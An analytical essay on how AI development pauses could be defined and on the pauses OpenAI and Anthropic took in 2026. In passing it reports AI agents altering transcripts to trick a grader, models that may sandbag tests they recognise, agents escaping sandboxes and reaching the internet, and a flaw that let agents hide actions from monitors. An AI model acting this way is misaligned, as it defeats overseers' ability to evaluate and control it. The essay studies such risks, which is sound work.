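Mowshowitz observes that the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, though the models came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's score, OpenAI could probably still have built its reasoning models, including GPT-5.2. It might have had to cancel GPT-4.5, a larger model that Mowshowitz names as the exception to the pattern.

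Pachocki's partial defence is that reasoning models drew out something GPT-4 already had. On this view, the mistake would have been setting the limit at GPT-4's level, and a limit at 0.95 would have prevented both GPT-4 and the reasoning models that followed.

Nobody could have known to choose 0.95, because, as Pachocki stresses, it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which score. A limit on log-perplexity would therefore need a margin for whatever post-training might later add, and nobody knows how large that margin should be. It would be safer to combine the limit with restrictions on post-training or with tests of the finished model, and OpenAI does say it wants other evaluations as well.

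Mowshowitz also questions how much the score explains. The mathematical breakthroughs came when OpenAI upgraded to a model at about 0.76, but its models were also improving in many other ways at the time. If some of those improvements caused the breakthroughs, a model at 0.70 might be less surprising than Pachocki expects, or a model still at 0.76 might be more surprising.

### Comparing one company's score with another's

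Different developers use different training and test data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. OpenAI calculated its figures on its own internal code, which outsiders can't see. Pachocki chose this code because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its pretraining, but he admits that it is a poor guide to the general abilities of older models such as GPT-3, given what they were trained on. A rival model that writes excellent prose but mediocre code would look further from the limit than it is. Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI has said it used little test data.

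Scores are also hard to compare because companies cut text into tokens of different lengths. If two models find the same 1,000-byte file equally hard to predict, with logarithms that add up to 200, a company that cuts the file into 250 tokens reports an average of 0.80 per token, while a company that cuts it into 200 longer tokens reports 1.00. OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If its graph doesn't correct for this, and the newer tokens are longer, GPT-5.2 may be a better predictor than its score suggests.

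Microsoft has shown that companies can overcome these obstacles when they cooperate. Mustafa Suleyman, its head of AI, reported that the company's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft already split text into tokens the same way as OpenAI, so the scores are comparable. Suleyman called this a special case and suggested that companies report bits per byte, which divides by the file's length in bytes instead of the number of tokens. In the example above, both companies would then report about 0.29. They would still need shared test data that none of them had trained on.

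Benchmark scores would also be less trustworthy if a limit depended on them, because companies might try to make their systems look less capable than they are. Companies usually want high scores, but one close to the limit would benefit from a lower score, and it could get one by leaving the kind of text the test contains out of its training data.

Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure for setting limits and hoped other companies would publish theirs. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. That is true, but it matters less for defining a pause, because a model can be wrong about many facts and still be dangerous. Anthropic has said it prefers tests of capability, but Mowshowitz complains that it has not named a concrete alternative. He suggests companies should at least publish how their scores change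 from one model to the next, which doesn't require comparing companies.

### Pausing when a model fails a test

The alternative Anthropic prefers, testing directly for dangerous abilities, has a precedent in *Coordinated Pausing*, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI published in 2023. They proposed five steps:

1. Developers or outside experts test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
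2. When a model fails, its developer pauses.
3. Other developers hear about it, directly or through an auditor, and pause related work too.
4. The first developer contains and studies the model and adds safety precautions.
5. Developers resume once they reach certain safety thresholds.

During the pause, the developer would stop training and fine-tuning the failed model and similar ones, stop releasing them, restrict access to similar models already on the market, and publish no related research. Alaga and Schuett were less sure whether companies should also stop doing the research. They described four versions of the scheme, ranging from a voluntary one that relies on public pressure to one required by law. Antitrust law is an obstacle to the versions in which rivals agree among themselves to stop, because competition authorities may see such an agreement as collusion.

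Unlike the 2023 open letter, this plan would require a pause only after a test found dangerous capabilities. But Alaga and Schuett left open how dangerous those capabilities must be, and called that threshold one of the most important and most difficult parts of the scheme. If it is too low, companies would have to stop constantly, and if it is too high, a dangerous model would pass. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but the experts who agreed could have had completely different views of what is sufficient.

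They also left open what makes another model "similar", and suggested comparing design, size, training data or compute. But a rival could reach the same hacking ability with a different design and carry on, while a company with a similarly built but harmless model would have to stop. It would make more sense to give every frontier model the test that the first one failed.

### Amodei's plan to let regulators block models

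Amodei wants a government to make the decision that *Coordinated Pausing* mostly left to developers. He set out the idea in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), where he complained that legislation moves far more slowly than AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Under Anthropic's accompanying framework, a government agency could block or withdraw models that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei compared this to inspecting aircraft before they go into service.

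The framework uses compute to decide whom to regulate and tests to decide what to block. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that it would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Using both measures is sensible because regulators can easily identify the large developers and do the difficult testing only on their models. Anthropic suggested moving to capability thresholds later, because dangerous models will probably need less and less compute.

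In November Amodei extended the plan to earlier stages of development. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile account, summarises his five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks before they train a new frontier model, use it internally or release it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could, after a defined administrative process, block the training, internal use or release. Another principle, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, concerns how companies develop AI rather than what a model can do.

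The extension would cover internal models such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Amodei had written in September that regulation should keep capabilities "in balance with safety". Together, these ideas amount to a capability threshold that rises as safeguards improve. Regulators could allow a model that is good at hacking if its developer had contained it well, but stop the same model at a careless company.

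For someone who wants a pause, the plan has the advantage of giving companies a reason to invest in safeguards while stopping only the projects that lack them. But if every company's safeguards satisfied the regulator, no project would stop, however capable the models became. The timing problem also returns, because a regulator asked to block a training run has no model to test and must rely on the developer's forecast.

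The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that such rules would burden newcomers and so protect Anthropic. The revenue and spending limits in the June framework partly answer this, because a small company would be exempt until it grew. The article also says that METR, one of the likely evaluators, has funding ties to people close to Anthropic. That objection is harder to dismiss because so much depends on someone's judgement of what is "unacceptable", and it is a good argument for government testers or several competing ones. Mowshowitz says Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws, and agrees with him on this. A developer could then face different thresholds for the same ability. The federal government is moving the other way for now. The Standard reports that a Trump executive order rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models.

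### What if the model knows it is being tested?

Every test-based scheme assumes that a model behaves roughly the same in the test as elsewhere. OpenAI expects this assumption to become less reliable. Pachocki predicts that as models improve, they will more often recognise when someone is evaluating or training them, and that the main current methods of checking their alignment will work less well.

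A model that recognises a test could do worse on purpose, for example by failing to find a security flaw it would find in real use. It would then stay below the threshold, and the pause would never start. It could also behave well only while someone was watching, which would make its safeguards seem to match its abilities when they did not. Agents may also interfere with the score. In the July incident, according to The American Conservative, OpenAI's agents altered transcripts of their own activity to trick the automated grader.

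Tests still give useful evidence, but they are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a well-defended test network can clearly do so. If it fails, it may lack the ability, it may be holding back, or the testers may not have given it the right tools and enough time. Capability testing had this limit even before models could recognise tests, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model. A regulator should therefore treat a failed attempt as weak evidence of safety and set the threshold some way below the ability it fears.

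Log-perplexity is probably harder for a model to fake, because developers can calculate it from the probabilities a pretrained model gives to each token, before post-training teaches it to pursue goals. This makes it a useful check on other tests. If a model's log-perplexity has fallen sharply but its scores on dangerous tasks haven't changed, testers should suspect the scores. But log-perplexity can't establish that a company is ready to go past the limit. For that, Pachocki wants better monitoring, and the developer would have to show that the monitoring works on models that may know when someone is checking.

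## Can a pause be defined by how AI is developed?

Lawmakers could also restrict how developers work, without measuring a training run's size or a model's ability. In two such proposals from the autumn of 2026, Amodei wants companies to wait before they use a new model to help build the next one, and a group of academics wants manufacturers to stop making chips that can train frontier models. Amodei's proposal responds to Ben's worry about AI building AI and would leave Anna's large training runs legal. The academics' proposal would stop those runs but still let models do research.

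### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence comes from METR, which examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave METR data on training, compute and the scores of unreleased models, and let it interview staff.

METR used Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's overall estimate for well-specified tasks is also about double the earlier rate, but it thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

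The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. If both central figures are right, Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI's help (1 + 0.2 × 0.9). So even a complete ban on using AI for AI research might only have returned the company to roughly its pace of 2024 and 2025, which was already fast.

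The doubling may be too high, because the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress on messier work may be slower. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. In informal polls, however, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

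Fist and Khan note that in public data, Epoch AI's index of capabilities showed no recent speed-up as of August. This doesn't contradict METR's estimate, which includes three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October and had not released. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and an otherwise steady rate of progress, but he thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading.

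Outsiders can't check this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

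That is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but it doesn't justify keeping them from a regulator. Someone who wants to limit AI-assisted research needs to know which uses of AI speed it up most, which is the information Anthropic withheld.

A regulator also should not rely on a company's own account. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. METR later found that the public version of Anthropic's August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

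METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and isn't confident. People at Anthropic still direct the research and use the models mainly as assistants.

### Amodei's speed limit

In September, Amodei suggested that the United States and its adversaries might agree to a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports that he thought this would be harder to agree on than testing models before release or banning AI-made biological weapons. On 30 November he proposed the limit as an American law and had Anthropic adopt a short version straight away.

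He calls full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", but considers uses such as writing code to filter data unremarkable. He proposes to draw a line between the two with a waiting period:

- **Anthropic's rule.** For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not apply it to research aimed at making future models more capable.
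- **The proposed law.** No company could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to enhance future frontier models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend this substantially.

The proposed law forbids more than Anthropic's rule does. If a new model writes training data for its successor, Anthropic could argue that this is production rather than research, but the model would still be enhancing a future model's capabilities.

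The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that Anthropic is six generations of Claude away from losing control of its AI. Six waits would then gain humanity only 84 days. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50 km/h, but he now thinks 85 would have been fairer.

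The longer waits in the proposed law would add up to much more:

| Wait for each generation | Total over six generations | Most generations possible in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 360 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 540 days | 4 |

The totals in the middle column are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during a wait. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that work stops. If the new model would make research twice as fast as the old one does, researchers get as much done in 14 days with the old model as they would in seven with the new one. The real delay is then seven days per generation, or 42 days over six generations. In general, if the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *w* days delays research by *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

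Waits can also overlap. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in about four months. With a 90-day wait, it could start training each model before the previous one's wait ended, as long as people and older models did the work. Its researchers would always be using models at least three months old, but the three waits together would take less than 270 days.

The last column shows the best argument for the speed limit. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. If each future model could build its successor in a day, there could be 365 generations in a year without a wait. If each new model had to wait 14 days before working on the next, there could be at most 26, and people would have two weeks to study each one. Fist and Khan worry that automated research could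 bring jumps as large as Mythos every week or even every day, which a short wait would make much less likely.

Häggström is right that waiting 14 days gains very little time at today's pace. But the wait matters more the faster models can build their successors, so Amodei is also right that even a short wait interrupts the fastest cycles of models building models.

But a wait doesn't cap capability, however long it lasts. When it ends, the company can use the new model without restriction, whatever the model can do. The speed limit doesn't restrict the total number of generations or how much better each one is than the last. A company limited to four generations a year has a reason to make each one a bigger step, for example by training it with much more compute. It could comply with the speed limit and still reach superintelligence, somewhat later.

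The limit would become a real pause on AI-built AI only if the agency extended the wait to, say, several years. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that everything then depends on the regulator, and that Amodei hasn't explained how to keep such powerful officials in check. This is a fair criticism of the longer version. The 14-day version has the opposite weakness, since Anthropic can drop it whenever it likes.

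The word "significantly" could also create a loophole. If a company trains ten models, each slightly better than the last, it could claim that none of them is significantly better and never wait. Congress could prevent this by requiring that each new model be compared with the last one that completed a wait.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but disagrees with him about how much time is needed. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If so, even 540 days would not be nearly enough. The group wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he thinks AI can be built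 safely.

### When does safety research improve capabilities?

Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety. Keeping the best model from the people trying to make models safe would be counterproductive. But the exemption requires distinguishing safety research from capability research, and the two often involve the same work.

Suppose a team wants to make a new model better at finding errors in code. Anthropic already has Claude review every proposed change to the company's code for bugs and security flaws. The company estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. A better checker could find a hole in a sandbox before an agent escapes through it, or detect that an AI-written change has switched off a monitor, so the team can honestly call this work safety research.

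The improved model would also speed up the development of its successor. Large training runs often fail because of small errors. In one case, a routine upgrade at Anthropic was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours, which would normally take two or three days. A better checker can also grade programs during reinforcement learning. If it catches subtle mistakes that an automatic test would miss, the next model gets a more accurate reward and learns to write better code.

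Research on supervision has the same double use. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of it in about a week, and the agents closed 97%. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models. If it had, developers could have used the method to control a dangerous model, or to train a more capable one on tasks that people can't grade.

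Anthropic's wording depends on intention, since it covers research "aimed at" improving capabilities. Two engineers could therefore run the same experiment, and only the one trying to improve capabilities would break the rule. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work is exempt, and compares the rule to the written instructions people give coding agents, which the agents sometimes ignore.

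A better test would be based on how the result is used. During the wait, the team could use its improved checker on sandboxes and monitors, but not on the code that trains future models or as a grader in reinforcement learning. An outside evaluator could check this from the company's records without guessing at anyone's motives. This would still leave a gap, because researchers could apply what they had learned to the next model as soon as the wait ended. The gap matters little for a two-week wait but would matter a lot for a pause of several years.

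The AI safety researcher Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that a company pausing on its own could instead define the pause by its existing teams. It would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capability research, and move those staff to alignment and products. This is easy to start because managers already know which team does what. But rivals organise their teams differently, so they couldn't easily copy the definition. Irving expects companies to adapt it with others over time. The definition also wouldn't settle what the code-checking team may do.

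Fist and Khan want the government to specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and to set careful thresholds for them. They argue that this could help people who disagree about how far automation will go, since a threshold has no effect if nobody reaches it. Their approach is sensible but unfinished. For example, they would encourage companies to use AI to patch flaws in open-source software, which takes much the same skill as debugging a training run.

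A government could avoid judging research by restricting how companies use their chips. The simplest option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to run models for outside users. Companies would then have no chips left to train models or use them for in-house research, which would satisfy both Anna and Ben. The requirement would also stop most safety research that needs a company's own chips, which is one reason the option works better as a stopgap than as a long pause.

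### The hardwired pause

In a working paper published in early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from universities including Berkeley, Stanford and Oxford proposed building such a restriction into the chips. Nautilus interviewed two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, for *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. They described a pause of about ten years on training new frontier models.

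Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train such models and make "inference-only" chips instead. These chips would restrict the operations that training needs and inference doesn't, so even a very large number of them would be of little practical use for training. Manufacturers could also make the chips run only approved models.

In the extreme case, the model is built into the chip, as the start-up Taalas has done with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, Taalas's chip permanently encodes the model's weights in silicon and produces about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200. Such chips have had limited commercial appeal because new models soon replace the ones they contain, a problem that a pause on new models would remove.

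Unlike the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez data centre bill, this plan would let companies keep building data centres, as long as they used only the permitted chips.

The plan relies on how few companies can make advanced chips. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday write in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that only the Dutch company ASML supplies the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on a single German company, Zeiss, for its mirrors. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the manufacture and packaging of advanced chips. They consider it infeasible today to build a secret plant for frontier AI chips. China has come closest to making everything itself, but Fithian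 says it can build only the second-best type of lithography machine and still needs foreign parts.

This is the strongest part of the plan. Barnett agrees that governments could track new production much more easily than chips already sold. The main risk is that someone invents a way to make AI chips without enormous factories, a possibility he calls speculative.

Governments would have to find and register most of the chips already in use, check that nobody was training on them, and phase them out as replacements arrived. Fithian expects registration to work because the chips are expensive and their sales and tax deductions leave records. He also argues that cheating would have to be on a very large scale, since he estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. The three professors concede in Mint that countries might not sustain the pause without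 a census of existing chips that is comprehensive enough.

Replacing the old chips would take time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that suitable inference-only chips were one to four years away. Some chips already sold for inference wouldn't be suitable, because buyers could probably adapt them for training easily. Designers would have to make the new chips deliberately bad at training, and governments with a lot to gain would try to get around those limits. For its first few years, then, the hardwired pause would depend on inspections, like an ordinary pause.

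### Could it last a decade?

A long pause usually gets harder to keep because the participants keep buying chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a case in which the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. As compute grows during those years, a country that secretly breaks the agreement needs less and less time to pass the frozen frontier, even if both sides were equally capable when they stopped. The hardwired pause largely avoids this problem, since the additional chips would be useless for training.

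It doesn't solve the problem of better training methods. Eichengreen and his co-authors say a pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. As a rough calculation, suppose a country can hide 1,000 training-capable chips for as long as Astra's training took, and a model worth cheating for needs ten times Astra's compute. The country would have a thousandth of the compute it needs. If training methods became twice as efficient each year, it would close that gap in about ten years.

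The pause would be safe for about seven and a half years at Tadepalli's estimated rate of 2.5-fold a year, but for only three years at tenfold a year. If the country could hide 10,000 chips, these periods would shrink to about five years and two years.

Progress would probably slow during the pause, because researchers would have fewer chips for testing new methods at scale. But many useful methods take very little compute to discover. Holliday is right that approved models couldn't train their successors on inference-only chips, but they could design better training methods, which people could test on a few old chips or save until the pause ended. A decade therefore seems possible but optimistic, unless governments also restrict research, as Scher and colleagues would.

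The pause also would not freeze what AI can do, because specialised chips would make long reasoning much faster. At the speed of the Taalas chip, 100,000 tokens of reasoning would take about six seconds. Users could modify a hardwired model slightly, since the Taalas chip has room for adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour.

The plan would also make serious flaws in approved models hard to fix. Owners couldn't retrain their models on inference-only chips, and if the weights were part of the silicon, an adapter might not be enough. The developers whose models won approval would face no new competitors for years, and the professors accept that these developers could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them.

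For research that needs training, the professors suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where people could use training-capable chips for declared, transparent work. Safety researchers would presumably need these preserves too. But whoever ran a preserve would have to decide which experiments to allow, and a proposal to train a better code checker would be as hard to classify there as it is at Anthropic. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) cautions against putting most technical and political effort into checking that chips do only inference. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is harder, but it would allow some training to continue.

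## What did OpenAI and Anthropic stop in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026 without waiting for a law or for each other. OpenAI stopped part of its post-training for two weeks in the summer and most work on its strongest models for 11 days in the autumn. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Both companies continued other AI development, and each decided for itself when to resume the paused work.

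### Anthropic's earlier promise

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to halt work that had become too dangerous for its safeguards. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) describes a case from February 2025 that nearly triggered the policy's stricter rules. Members of the safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company was about to release, might help people make biological weapons. If it could, Anthropic would need stronger safeguards, and if those weren't ready, it would have to weaken the model or postpone the release. Staff tested the model for almost a week and found it less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called even this short delay painful because of market pressure.

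In early 2026 Anthropic loosened the promise so that it no longer has to halt dangerous work when it has no significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for this exception is that if a careful company stops but a careless competitor a few weeks behind keeps going, the competitor soon builds the same thing and the pause achieves very little.

But the exception could cover nearly every case, depending on whether a lead of a few months counts as "significant", since Amodei says US companies are rarely further apart than that. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that by holding back Mythos from February to June, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". So he thinks the company had a lead of several months around the time it loosened the promise.

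In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes the simpler promise that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. This promise doesn't depend on having a lead, but it does depend on what Anthropic's leaders believe, which outsiders can't check.

### OpenAI's two weeks in the summer

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Its two main reasons were the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

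The two-week pause was one of several halts, which had different lengths:

- Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited, more secure way to execute code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed the remaining work case by case.
- For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.
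- Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, with no starting date.
- Many training and evaluation jobs involving Astra were also still waiting to move to more secure systems. Safety and alignment work had priority in the move.

During the pause, OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations to study how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. Some of the work it had stopped remained stopped after two weeks. Fortune's (2026) summary of this as a two-week pause in AI training is therefore imprecise.

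OpenAI also kept preparing Astra for customers and released it on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause. PauseAI would see this as finishing a product that nobody should have built. OpenAI's conduct looks much better by Amodei's standard of taking adequate time over safeguards, because the company used those weeks to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring.

Outsiders could confirm very little of this. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI told the outlet earlier in August that it was pausing some work. But OpenAI published its account only after the two weeks were over, and the account gives no start or end date.

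Anthropic did not join OpenAI's pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a few days earlier Anthropic had pointed to its 186-page risk report and argued that it didn't need to pause as long as its safeguards held. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. That claim is hard to accept in full, because KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists a 30 July announcement in which Anthropic disclosed, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, that Claude had hacked three organisations.

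In August 2026, OpenAI had the kind of test result that would have led its rivals to pause too under the scheme proposed in *Coordinated Pausing*, but its closest rival did not pause.

### OpenAI's 11 days in the autumn

On 20 September, a research model that OpenAI was training gained limited internet access, which the company's safety argument for the run had assumed it couldn't do. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as quoted in Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026).

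This halt was much broader than the one in August. AI models need tools to run code and carry out experiments, so a ban on tool use also stops most of the work a model can do on its successor. For those 11 days, OpenAI came close to satisfying both Anna and Ben. But the halt covered only its "most capable" models, and staff could presumably keep using weaker ones.

OpenAI also said it would never resume training the model that had reached the internet, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour. KTVU reports that on 28 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI halted the rollout of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

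OpenAI used the pause to attack its own systems, setting teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. One of the flaws OpenAI found was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. OpenAI repaired the flaws it found and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

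During the pause, OpenAI found holes in its research systems that it had missed while training, which is good evidence that even a short pause can be useful. It is weaker evidence that the systems were safe by 1 October. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity", which does not rule out routes that take some effort to exploit.

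OpenAI alone decided that the pause could end, and it explained the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research had published weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a separate review earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that neither organisation had verified the fixes.

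Some changes outlasted the pause. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarises OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. According to the summary, OpenAI's frontier training now takes place without live internet access. OpenAI also asks for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a piece of work is safe enough, and it accepts that these will slow its releases. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had called for written safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. The company admitted that making safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation was still an aspiration.

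The November document also describes a "Control Room" that can cut off a research job's further output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Someone still has to notice the problem and give that order. In August the company was aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the job.

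### Anthropic's postponed training run

Amodei announced Anthropic's delay on 30 November. He said the company wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment before training the next generation, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He could extend the delay if the company was "not satisfied" with its progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

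OpenAI had interrupted work in progress, while Anthropic started a training run late. News reports confused the two. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported in October both that Anthropic had "paused training" of its next flagship model and that it had delayed the run.

NDTV's report was about the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, which the company filed publicly on 26 October, so investors could read about the delay five weeks before Amodei's essay. Anthropic said in the prospectus that the delay was more than a month and was meant to protect against the theft of model weights and intellectual property. In November Amodei added alignment as a reason. The two accounts are compatible, but the difference matters because better security protects Anthropic's property as well as the public, whereas alignment work is more directly about safety.

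The prospectus also disclosed a second pause, which has drawn less attention than the one Amodei announced. During cybersecurity tests, four Anthropic models escaped their test environments and entered real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic then suspended some of its cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments. This looks much more like OpenAI's pauses, because it was a response to models escaping. Amodei's statement that no incident was involved applies only to the pretraining run.

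Most of the company's other work continued, including smaller-scale pretraining research. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. But it held some newer models back from general release until it had better classifiers, which are programs that detect attempts at misuse.

Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was now transferring more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. Anthropic had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

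If these people stay in their new jobs, the transfers could slow Anthropic's capabilities work more than the delay does. The transfers also partly achieve the team-based pause that Irving suggested.

### Was Anthropic's delay real?

Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, a reader called Archimedes asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. The three unreleased models in METR's estimate make this plausible. If so, Anthropic gave up much less than six weeks.

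There are also good reasons to believe that Anthropic delayed something. Tech Trenches, which is hostile to Anthropic, accepts this because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Jacob Young, another reader of StanislavKrym's post, expects that somebody inside the company would say so if the delay were a cover for racing ahead. Most likely, Anthropic did postpone the run, but outsiders can't tell how much this will delay its next model.

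Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic kept shipping products, but this is weak evidence against a pause in pretraining. The models Anthropic released in September and November must have been pretrained before the delay began, so they would have come out on time even if the company had stopped all pretraining for six weeks. Any effect on products would appear only in 2027.

Anthropic's share price is poor evidence for or against the related argument that investors did not treat the delay as costly. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. But the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced some funds to buy it. Investors could also have known about the delay since October.

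### The pauses compared

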